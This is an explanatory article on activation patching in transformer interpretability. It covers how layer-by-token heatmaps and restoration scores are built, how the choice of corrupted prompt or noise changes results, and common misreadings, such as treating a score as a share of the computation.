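# Common misreadings of activation patching heatmaps in transformer interpretability

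## How an activation patching heatmap is made

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which internal states of a neural network carry the information behind a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and is mostly applied to language models. Researchers usually present the results as a heatmap, with the model's layers along one axis and the words of the prompt along the other. The colour of each square shows the size of the effect. It depends on several choices that the heatmap doesn't show, so two heatmaps that look the same can come from quite different experiments.

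### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We can treat the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" as seven tokens, one per word, although real models often split rare names into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the seven vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer has two parts. The first is attention, in which several attention heads work in parallel, each taking information from the vectors at some positions and adding it to the vectors at others. The second is the MLP, a small feed-forward network, which then processes the vector at each position separately.

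Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream at a position is the token's embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added there. In symbols, following Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

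h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what attention adds in that layer, and m(i, l) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position, the one above "of", into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

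In models that generate text from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Information about the Colosseum can therefore reach the vector at "is" but not the vector at the first "The".

### Three runs and one number

Activation patching starts with a pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) builds its pair from landmarks, and this section uses a slightly longer version. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", which it completes with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is also well-formed and answerable, and the label only marks the contrast. The experiment then runs the model three times.

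1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt while the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream at the second token after layer 10, the researcher swaps in the saved Colosseum state.

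*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes the procedure formally. The model computes its states in their normal order, the saved value replaces the computed one at the patched location, and the computation continues. Everything before the patch therefore stays as the Louvre prompt made it. The later layers at that position, and the later positions that read from it, combine the Colosseum state with the surrounding Louvre states, a mixture that neither prompt produces by itself.

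To compare the runs, the researcher needs to reduce each output to one number. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. For this pair, it is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", so it is positive when the model favours Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, partly because it doesn't change when both logits rise equally, as when a component raises the logits of all city names by the same amount.

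A logit difference of +2 means little without knowing where the other two runs stood. Researchers therefore rescale it into a restoration score:

restoration score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and that patching at the second token after layer 10 raises the corrupted run's difference to +2. The patch has moved the logit difference by 2 − (−4) = 6, out of a gap of 4 − (−4) = 8, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. This score sets the colour of one cell of the heatmap.

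Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise in the same way, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. Scores can fall outside that range, because a patch can overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model in the opposite direction (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The formula is also unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, avoids this by keeping only prompt pairs with a gap above 0.5 and a positive clean value.

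### Denoising and noising

The experiment so far used denoising, which copies a clean state into the corrupted run. This tests whether the copied state is enough to restore the clean behaviour while the rest of the input remains corrupted. In noising, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher copies in a state from the Louvre run. This tests whether the model needs the clean state to answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. The results can differ for the same state when components can compensate for one another or work only in combination.

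Under noising, the same formula gives a score of 1 when the patch does nothing, and the distance below 1 measures the patch's effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copying the Louvre state into the clean run drops the logit difference from +4 to −1. The score is then (−1 + 4)/8 = 0.375. The legend of a noising plot has to make clear whether a bright colour means that the behaviour survived or broke, because a reader who assumes denoising will read the plot backwards.

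### Filling the grid

To fill the grid, the researcher repeats the third run for every combination of layer and position, starting each time from the unpatched corrupted prompt. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that each cell requires a separate pass through the model, and argues for an approximation that takes less compute. A seven-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, requires 336 patched runs in addition to the clean and corrupted ones.

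Nanda works through such a sweep on GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the answer to "John". In the early layers, the effect appears at the position of the replaced name. It shifts around layers 7 and 8, and after that it appears at the final token. Nanda cautions that this tracks how information about which name came second moves through the network, not the computation the model performs with it. A different algorithm that moved the name itself and only later checked for duplicates could produce the same heatmap.

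Heatmap layouts vary. Nanda plots layers from top to bottom, whereas Meng and colleagues plot tokens from top to bottom and layers from left to right. Some heatmaps show results for a single prompt pair, such as the layer-by-token maps that *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) produces for each example, and others show an average over many pairs.

The position axis also assumes that the two prompts line up. Zhang and Nanda ensure this by replacing the key tokens with the same number of other tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles prompts of unequal length by matching landmarks in the text, such as section headings and option labels, and interpolating between them. With this method, a patch goes into the corresponding region of the other prompt, but not necessarily onto a token with the same role.

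### What the researcher copies

The researcher can also patch the output of a single attention layer, MLP or attention head, which replaces much less than patching the residual stream. After layer 10, the residual stream at "Colosseum" contains the word's embedding and everything the first ten layers added to it, and a residual-stream patch replaces all of that. A patch of the layer-10 MLP output replaces only what that MLP added and leaves the rest of the stream from the Louvre prompt unchanged. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* patches residual streams, heads and MLPs and scores them all with one formula, so the same colour can represent interventions of very different size.

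| State copied from the clean run | What a cell at layer 10, position "Colosseum", measures |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 10 | The joint effect of the embedding and all additions in layers 1 to 10 at this position |
| Attention output of layer 10 | The effect of what attention brought to this position in that layer |
| MLP output of layer 10 | The effect of what that MLP added at this position |
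| One head in layer 10 | The effect of that head's addition at this position |
| MLP outputs in a ten-layer window around layer 10 | The joint effect of ten MLP additions at this position |

Heatmaps of individual attention heads often have no position axis. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, patch a head's output at all positions at once, so each cell stands for one head in one layer.

Heatmaps made with windows need particular care because each patch covers several layers but the axis label gives only one. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the labelled layer to five above it. Their best-known figure shows three heatmaps side by side, for hidden states (their term for the residual stream), MLPs and attention. Each cell reflects one restored vector in the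 first heatmap and up to ten in the other two. Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of MLP layers together gave more pronounced peaks than patching the same layers one by one and adding up the effects.

The phrase "the residual stream at layer 10" is ambiguous. *Temporal Preference Concepts* distinguishes patching before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP within a layer. Nanda patches at the start of the layer, so a cell in row 10 excludes layer 10's contribution, while other authors patch at the end and include it. This difference alone can shift the same result by one row between two plots.

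Some sweeps patch more than the labelled layer or head. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) patches the labelled layer together with all later ones, at most of the prompt's positions, and also copies the final token's query vector, which governs where that token attends. A bright cell at layer 10 in such a plot could therefore result from the patch at layer 25. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) patches single heads in layer 14 while partly or fully restoring the residual stream from layer 13, because a single head's output had almost no effect when everything around it stayed corrupted. It also reports the effect of the restoration alone, so readers can see what the head adds.

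### Causal tracing and the other names

The heatmaps that made the method widely known came from a variant that Meng and colleagues called causal tracing, which uses no second prompt. They used it to study how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt unchanged. In the corrupted run, they use the same prompt but add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they repeat the procedure with ten noise samples for each text. In the third run, which is a denoising run, they keep the noise, restore one hidden state to its clean value, and let the model compute the rest.

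In the running example, causal tracing would add noise to the embedding of "Colosseum" rather than replace the word with "Louvre". The corrupted run would then have no definite wrong answer, so there would be no score for "Paris" to subtract. Meng and colleagues instead measure the probability of the correct answer, and they report differences without dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Over 1,000 statements, the noise cut that probability from 27.0% to 8.5% on average, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15, the peak among the middle layers. They also conclude that MLPs in those layers store the facts, but that conclusion rests on more than this measurement and needs a separate argument.

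Some authors now use "causal tracing" for the noise method and others for any denoising experiment, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. In its narrow sense, it refers only to the procedure of Meng and colleagues.

An older name for activation patching, causal mediation analysis, reflects its origin in the statistics of medical treatment. A drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. The aspirin is then a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a gendered pronoun. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she"; after "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they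 changed the prompt but held a neuron at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt and gave the neuron the value it would have had under the man prompt, which is an activation patch. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe patching as an estimate of the natural indirect effect, but warn that the estimate also includes interactions with other components.

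Activation patching is also called interchange intervention. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped vectors between two inputs at a chosen location in BERT. To test whether the vector there played the role of a particular variable in a simple algorithm, they checked whether the output changed as the algorithm would predict. In this line of work, the base input is the one the model processes, and the source input is the one that supplies the state. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the two terms typically mean the same thing, although some authors also use "activation patching" for ablations, which overwrite a state with zeros or an average.

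### One bright cell in words

The score of 0.75 in the worked cell means that, when the model processed the Louvre prompt, replacing the second token's residual stream after layer 10 with its value from the Colosseum prompt moved the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" three quarters of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value. A description of the result has to name the prompts, the patched state, the direction of the patch and the measure.

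*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this restraint in interpreting an experiment on Mamba-130M, a small language model that is not a transformer. Patching in a clean state from the second-to-last layer recovers about 98% of the gap on each of two tasks, and the paper concludes that the state is "close to sufficient for this readout intervention". *Negative Before Positive* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar measurement. For each prompt, it records the layer whose patch changes the model's valence score (a measure of positive or negative sentiment) the most and treats that layer as the place where the signal is "most causally concentrated", although the measurement establishes only which layer's patch changed the score the most.

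The result for the example cell is easy to reword in several such ways. Some readers say that the model stores the Colosseum's location in layer 10, that it works out the answer there, or that the patched state is responsible for 75% of the answer. Others conclude that the model could not say "Rome" without that state, though testing this requires noising, or that the dark cells around it play no part. It is also easy to turn a result for one pair of landmarks into a claim about how the model recalls facts.

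## What the chosen pair of prompts lets the plot show

A patch replaces one state with another, so only the difference between the two states can change the output. Write h(clean) and h(corrupted) for the residual stream at one position and layer in the two runs. Denoising adds

d = h(clean) − h(corrupted)

to the stream in the corrupted run and changes nothing else at that point. Noising subtracts the same d from the clean run. Whatever the two states have in common cancels. Where they are identical, d is zero, the patched run repeats the corrupted run, and the restoration score is exactly 0.

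In the Colosseum and Louvre pair, this happens at the first token. Both prompts begin with "The", and the vector there doesn't depend on later tokens, so its cells are blank at every layer. Less obviously, it also happens when a component strongly affects the prediction on both prompts but produces the same output. Suppose a late MLP responds to "in the city of" by raising the logits of all city names by 5. Without it, the model might answer "Italy" instead of "Rome". But the MLP adds the same vector in both runs, so patching its output changes nothing and the cell stays blank. The same goes for any component that detects that the text is English.

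Patching a component can change the result only if the component's output differs between the two prompts. An attention head that carries landmark information to the final position may perform the same operation on both prompts, but it carries different content in each, so it can show an effect in the heatmap.

In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses components that identify the answer as a country or the sentence as being about a political leader, because swapping the names doesn't affect them.

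With the same clean prompt, a different second prompt would expose different components. For the Colosseum prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest swapping in the Louvre to find where the model processes the landmark, using an Italian version of the sentence to find where it represents the language, and changing the wording to "in the country of" to find what determines which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

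### One task, several corruptions

The choice is harder when a prompt has several parts that matter, as in the indirect-object task from Nanda's sweep of GPT-2 Small. One prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of this prompt and the property each one traces.

| Change to the clean prompt | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
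|---|---|---|
| New names in the same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| The other name repeats | John and Mary … Mary | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| The two names trade places throughout | Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the indirect object, which stays in second position |
| No name repeats | John and Mary … Alice | Specifics of the task, such as whether any name repeats |
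| All names change and none repeats | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

The third row follows their example. They describe the names in it as keeping the same roles, but that description would fit "Mary and John … John" instead.

Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of prompts matters in GPT-2 Small. They patched the output of each attention head in turn, averaged the effects over 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected five heads that helped the model: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 (written as layer.head). Only 9.9 is one of the three Name Movers, heads that earlier work found to attend from the final token to a name and raise that name's logit.

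They then replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third alone. This time the helpful heads were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three Name Movers. The S-Inhibition heads, whose output largely determines which name the Name Movers copy, no longer appeared, although three of the four had appeared with the other corruption. The two lists of helpful heads share only one head. Someone who saw only one of these heatmaps would miss heads that rank highest in the other. The cut-off exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since a head just below it can still have a real effect.

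Zhang and Nanda attribute the different results to what each corruption traces. Changing the repeated name traces which name is the indirect object, or where it appears. Changing the first two names while keeping their positions traces the names themselves. They recommend trying several choices of token wherever the task allows.

Full layer-by-position plots show the same dependence. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small under three corruptions of the indirect-object task. They measured the change in the correct name's logit without dividing it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

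| Corruption | What changes | Colour limit | Where the effects lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| name_swap | A distractor replaces one name | 3.23 logits | Positive at early positions and at the last two tokens |
| abba | The two names trade places | 5.48 logits | Strongest at middle positions, with a distinct negative band |
| second_subject_swap | The subject of the second sentence | 1.25 logits | Weaker, but still structured |

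With all three corruptions, the effects concentrate in layers 5 to 10, so the heatmaps differ more by position than by layer. Their colours are easy to misjudge because each heatmap's colour scale has its own limit. An effect of 1.25 logits reaches full colour in the second_subject_swap plot but less than a quarter of the scale in the abba plot. A reader who compares the panels by eye will wrongly see three patterns of similar strength.

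Each of these heatmaps averages only eight selected examples, so their finer details deserve little weight. The comparison between name_swap and abba is also confounded, because the prompts differ in how often each name occurs. A classifier given only such surface features distinguished them with an accuracy of 1.000. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore built second_subject_swap to match abba's name counts. On that pair, the surface classifier's accuracy fell to 0.550, close to guessing, while a classifier that used the patching effects stayed at 1.000. Name counts alone therefore do not explain the difference in patterns, at least in these two sets of prompts.

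### Noise compared with a second prompt

Causal tracing uses noise in place of a second prompt, but it still contrasts a subject that the model can recognise with one that it can't. Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of this method with token replacement.

For factual recall, they made 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They corrupted the subject either by swapping it for the other prompt's subject or by adding noise at the level Meng and colleagues had used. They then restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time.

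With noise corruption, the plot has a clear peak around layer 16, consistent with the result that made causal tracing famous. With token replacement, the researchers described the peak as "not salient at all", whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. The model, facts and patched states were the same under both types of corruption.

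Zhang and Nanda explicitly don't claim that the peak under noise is an artefact, and another of their experiments shows why. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, short arithmetic problems with two worked examples, and corrupted the two numbers in the final problem. For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper concentration across MLP layers, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore doesn't inflate every peak, and a reader can't correct for it by mentally shrinking the bright region.

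Results for attention heads also depend on the corruption method. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt either by adding noise to "45" or by replacing it with "01". They describe the resulting sets of heads as mostly disjoint, which is too strong for the logit difference, since each method picked out five helpful heads and three were the same. Adding noise also picked out three harmful heads that replacement did not, and its heatmaps looked scattered, while the replacement heatmaps were easy to read.

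One possible reason for the gap in factual recall is that noise removes more information than token replacement does. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in some city, but noise can destroy it. Part of the peak near layer 16 might then come from restoring that information. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in the logit difference, which doesn't change when the logits of both candidate answers rise equally.

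The other possible reason is that noise damages the mechanism under study. A noisy embedding matches no word, so later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence for this in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When token replacement makes the other name the answer, the heads show the same pattern with the names swapped. Under noise, they give 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other, which matches their behaviour on neither the clean prompts nor the token-replaced ones.

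This changes the apparent importance of other heads. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads fully recovered the model's preference under token replacement, with a score of 1.04, but scored only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other noisy signals still reach the Name Movers and disturb them. The S-Inhibition heads behaved the same way on the clean prompt in both experiments, so the lower score does not measure how much that behavior matters. Noise also reversed the sign of head 0.10's effect, making the head appear harmful even though it helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred twice.

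The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. The corrupted run then no longer serves as a baseline that lacks the information needed to answer.

### States that no prompt produces

Researchers call an internal state divergent when it falls outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured divergence for three methods related to patching. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of states. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state from a small number of learned features. Distributed alignment search patches only a learned subspace of the state. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's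 distance, which is how far the altered states would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of natural ones. All three distances exceeded the baseline, which compares natural states with each other.

They didn't measure Gaussian noise themselves, but cite Zhang and Nanda's attention results on it. Readers therefore can't use their figures to judge how far the activations behind a causal tracing heatmap are from natural states. The figures do show that divergence is common even in methods that use no random noise.

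A short proof in the same paper shows why. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. In general, mixing coordinates is always safe only if every combination of individually natural values is also natural.

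The argument also applies to an ordinary heatmap cell if we treat the states at all positions as one long vector. Patching one position then mixes coordinates from two natural vectors. Token replacement has an advantage over noise because a real prompt produced the copied state, but that state may not fit its new surroundings. Zhao lists such incompatibility and redundant circuits among the limits of the method.

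In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) report a patching result that seems to depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four lettered options and built two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that moved the correct letter and one that moved the correct content. They then copied the residual stream at the line break after an option into the option with the same letter, and scored the result with the restoration formula, applied only to the clean answer's logit. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the patch scored 0.937 when the letter had moved and 0.178 when the content had moved.

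When Wong and colleagues copied only one direction of the vector, which a classifier had associated with correctness, the score in the moved-content case rose to 0.747, so the low score for the full patch does not necessarily mean that the copied state contained little of use. They suggest that the full patch clashed with the surrounding text. In Qwen3-8B, the order was reversed, with full-patch scores of 0.717 for the moved letter and 0.910 for the moved content, so the effect of a given contrast may not carry over from one model to another.

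Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless for many claims when it lies in directions that the later layers ignore. It is a problem when it activates "hidden pathways", their term for parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They build a small network in which every natural example of class A activates either the first or the second of three hidden units. Patching an example of class B with the mean difference makes the network answer "A", but in one of two cases it does so only by activating the third unit. The output then confirms the researcher's hypothesis through a pathway that no natural example of A uses.

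Similarly, a bright cell in a noise-based heatmap shows only that restoring the corresponding state helps a model whose inputs have been damaged. Repeating the sweep with real replacement prompts would test whether the effect depends on that damage. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only where suitable replacements are unavailable.

### "The model does the task here"

Suppose a heatmap for the indirect-object task has a bright patch at the final token around layer 9, and a reader concludes that GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects there. The heatmap covers only one pair of prompts, so drawing this conclusion about the task requires assuming that everything the model computes for the task gives different results on the two prompts.

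The two prompts usually differ in only part of what the task requires. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the model has to work out which name isn't repeated. It also has to work out that a name should come next, and probably that it should be one already in the sentence. Both are still true if the corrupted prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so the components that work them out could be essential and still not show up on the heatmap.

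*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this using Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the right answer is known. One such model computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in its second layer has a direct connection from the input, and it uses this connection only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Overwriting the value with zeros removes the position information, which shows that the program needs the connection.

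Researchers working on automated search for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour, had defined the correct circuit by overwriting activations with zeros. Their three search methods instead used values from other inputs or approximated doing so. Because of this mismatch, all three methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the search methods and applied all three to individual connections, each recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", where ablation means any replacement meant to remove information. Wong and colleagues make the same point about patching: the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

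For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend overwriting states with zeros if the analysis should include the mechanism that decides to output a name. If the analysis takes that decision for granted and examines how the model picks the right name, they recommend using averages over similar sentences, which preserve whatever those sentences share. However, an all-zero vector may be as unnatural as a noisy one.

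Benchmark results suggest that the choice also matters in larger comparisons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits on a benchmark that assigns a fixed counterfactual prompt to each input, so that every method faces the same contrast. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the full model, one fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small when its search used counterfactual prompts, but 0.29 when it used averages. The evaluation always used counterfactual prompts, which gave an advantage to the search that also used them. On a set of harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.18 and 0.20.

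The bright patch at the final token supports a narrower claim, that the residual stream there carries the difference between "John repeats" and "Mary repeats" in a form that later layers can use to choose a name. Testing whether the model depends on anything else for the task requires further contrasts, such as those in the other rows of Heimersheim and Nanda's table, or an ablation that also removes the information the prompts share.

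### When a narrow contrast is a strength

However, the contrast between the prompts is narrow on purpose. Removing a component that the model needs for English grammar will spoil its answer about the Colosseum, but doing so doesn't show how the model handles landmarks. A well-chosen pair holds grammar constant. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) argues that easier interventions tend to pick out low-level components irrelevant to the question, whereas prompts that differ in subtle ways isolate components with specific roles.

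That paper also shows how a narrow contrast can support a demanding test. It studies problems in which the model must infer an intermediate concept and combine it with the kind of answer the prompt requires. If a component carries the intermediate concept, patching it in from the other prompt should make the model use that prompt's concept but still give the kind of answer the original prompt requires. Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to produce that answer.

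Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between the two prompts for exploration, because these help show what each component tracks. Small differences also make denoising, which tends to be insensitive, more likely to register an effect, and noising, which tends to be oversensitive, less likely to.

The reply holds when the claim is about what varies between the prompts, as in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025). Each prompt there has some content, an instruction and a directive about the answer's format. Only the instruction differs within a pair, for example by asking for the last letter of a word instead of the first. The tokens line up, the change reverses the correct answer, and the prompt contains all the information needed, so recalled facts can't interfere. A bright cell is therefore good evidence about where the model carries the effect of the instruction,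 but not about how the model processed the content. When the content comes before the instruction, its states are identical in both runs, so its cells must be blank.

A change to a prompt can be less narrow than it looks. Repeating "Mary" instead of "John" changes both which name is the answer and whether the answer appeared first or second in the sentence, so a bright cell could reflect either difference. Exchanging the two names throughout changes the name but keeps the position, so running both contrasts can separate the two explanations. The unequal name counts in the GPT-2 Small heatmaps are another example of an unintended difference.

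A narrow contrast also fails to show that a list of components is complete. To test completeness, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then noises all the components outside the circuit at once and checks that the behaviour survives. With a narrow contrast, most of those components would receive nearly the same values as before, so the test would be too easy to pass.

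### What the caption has to state

A caption should let a reader work out what d contains. It should include at least both prompts in full, or a template with an example of each, and the two answers that the metric compares. It should also state what the prompts have in common, because the plot can't show it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* sets a useful standard with a table that gives an example of a clean and a corrupted prompt for each type of corruption.

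If the heatmap averages over several pairs, the caption should give the number of pairs and the rule for choosing them. Keeping only pairs that the model clearly distinguishes is reasonable, but the plot then describes only those pairs. If the corruption adds noise to the embeddings, the caption should name the affected tokens, the noise strength relative to the spread of the embeddings, and the number of noise samples. If several corruptions appear side by side, the panels should share one colour scale, or the caption should give the limit for each panel.

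For the running example, a sufficient caption might read:

> This heatmap shows denoising in GPT-2 XL for one prompt pair. Each cell shows the effect of copying the residual stream after one layer, at one token, from the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" into the run on "The Louvre is in the city of". The prompts differ only in the landmark and share the same language, relation and type of answer. Colour shows the restoration score for the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

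## What the colour scale measures, and why it is not a share

A restoration score of 0.4 means that one patch moved the output metric 40% of the way from its value in the corrupted run to its value in the clean run. It doesn't mean that the patched state performs 40% of the computation or holds 40% of the information. The formula's denominator is the gap between the two runs' values, both of which come from the model's output, and no term counts components, computation or information. The Celsius scale similarly sets 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water, and water at 40 °C doesn't contain 40% of the heat of boiling water.

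In the running example, the logit difference ("Rome" minus "Paris") is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a difference of −4 + 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, so "Paris" still has the higher logit. The two logits are equal at a score of 0.5, and "Rome" has the higher logit above that. The score at which they are equal depends on the clean and corrupted values. If these were +6 and −2, the gap would still be 8, but the logits would be equal at 0.25.

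### One effect, different scores

Suppose a researcher patches the same attention head for two pairs of landmarks, and the patch raises the logit difference by 2 each time. The model distinguishes the first pair well, with a gap of 8 logits between the clean and corrupted runs, but barely distinguishes the second, with a gap of only 2. Dividing by the gap gives the head a score of 2/8 = 0.25 on the first pair and 2/2 = 1.0 on the second. Someone comparing the heatmaps would conclude that the head matters four times as much for the second pair, although patching it changed the output by the same amount in both.

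In a heatmap for one pair of prompts, every cell has the same denominator, so dividing by it changes the labels on the colour bar but not the pattern. The problem arises when a reader compares pairs or a researcher averages over them.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

A restoration score is not a share, because it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run. A patch that raises it from −4 to +6 scores 10/8 = 1.25, and one that lowers it to −6 scores −2/8 = −0.25. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a negative value as a shift away from the run that supplied the state, which is a good literal reading.

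A score can exceed 1 because some attention heads consistently lower the correct answer's logit. If a researcher restores the components that favour the answer but leaves these heads in their corrupted state, the model may favour the answer more strongly than in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an analysis can seem to recover all of the behaviour, or more, when it has found half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones.

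Miller and colleagues discuss a similar-looking percentage for testing circuits, the "logit difference recovered", which divides the logit difference after the intervention by the full model's. It doesn't subtract a corrupted baseline, so its zero point differs from the restoration score's. If the patched run's logit difference is +2 in the running example, the restoration score is 0.75, but the logit difference recovered is 2/4 = 50%. At −1, the restoration score is still positive, at 0.375, but the logit difference recovered is −25%. A negative logit difference recovered means that the model favours the wrong answer, whereas a negative restoration score means that the patch made the corrupted run even less like the clean one.

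Sometimes even the clean run isn't a natural endpoint for the scale. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and patches states from a clean prompt with 60 and 10 into a corrupted prompt with 3 and 10. When a patch works, the model answers 3, because it has taken the position of the larger number from the clean prompt but not the value 60. The paper therefore measures the logit of 3 minus the logit of 10 (using the first digit of each number) and calls the normalised result position recovery.

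In the clean run, however, the right answer is 60, so there is no reason to expect the model to favour 3 over 10, and the clean value of this metric can be negative. If it is negative, the model still favours 10 even at a score of 1. According to the paper, the denominator, which averages 10 to 13 logits, only provides a scale for comparing sites and cases. A full effect need not equal 1, and the score can fall outside the range 0 to 1.

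### Counting one signal several times

Suppose the information that the landmark is the Colosseum passes unchanged through the residual stream at the second token from layer 5 to layer 7. Patching that position after any one of these three layers restores the answer completely, for a score of 1.0. The three scores add up to 3 because each comes from a separate run that patches the same signal at a different layer.

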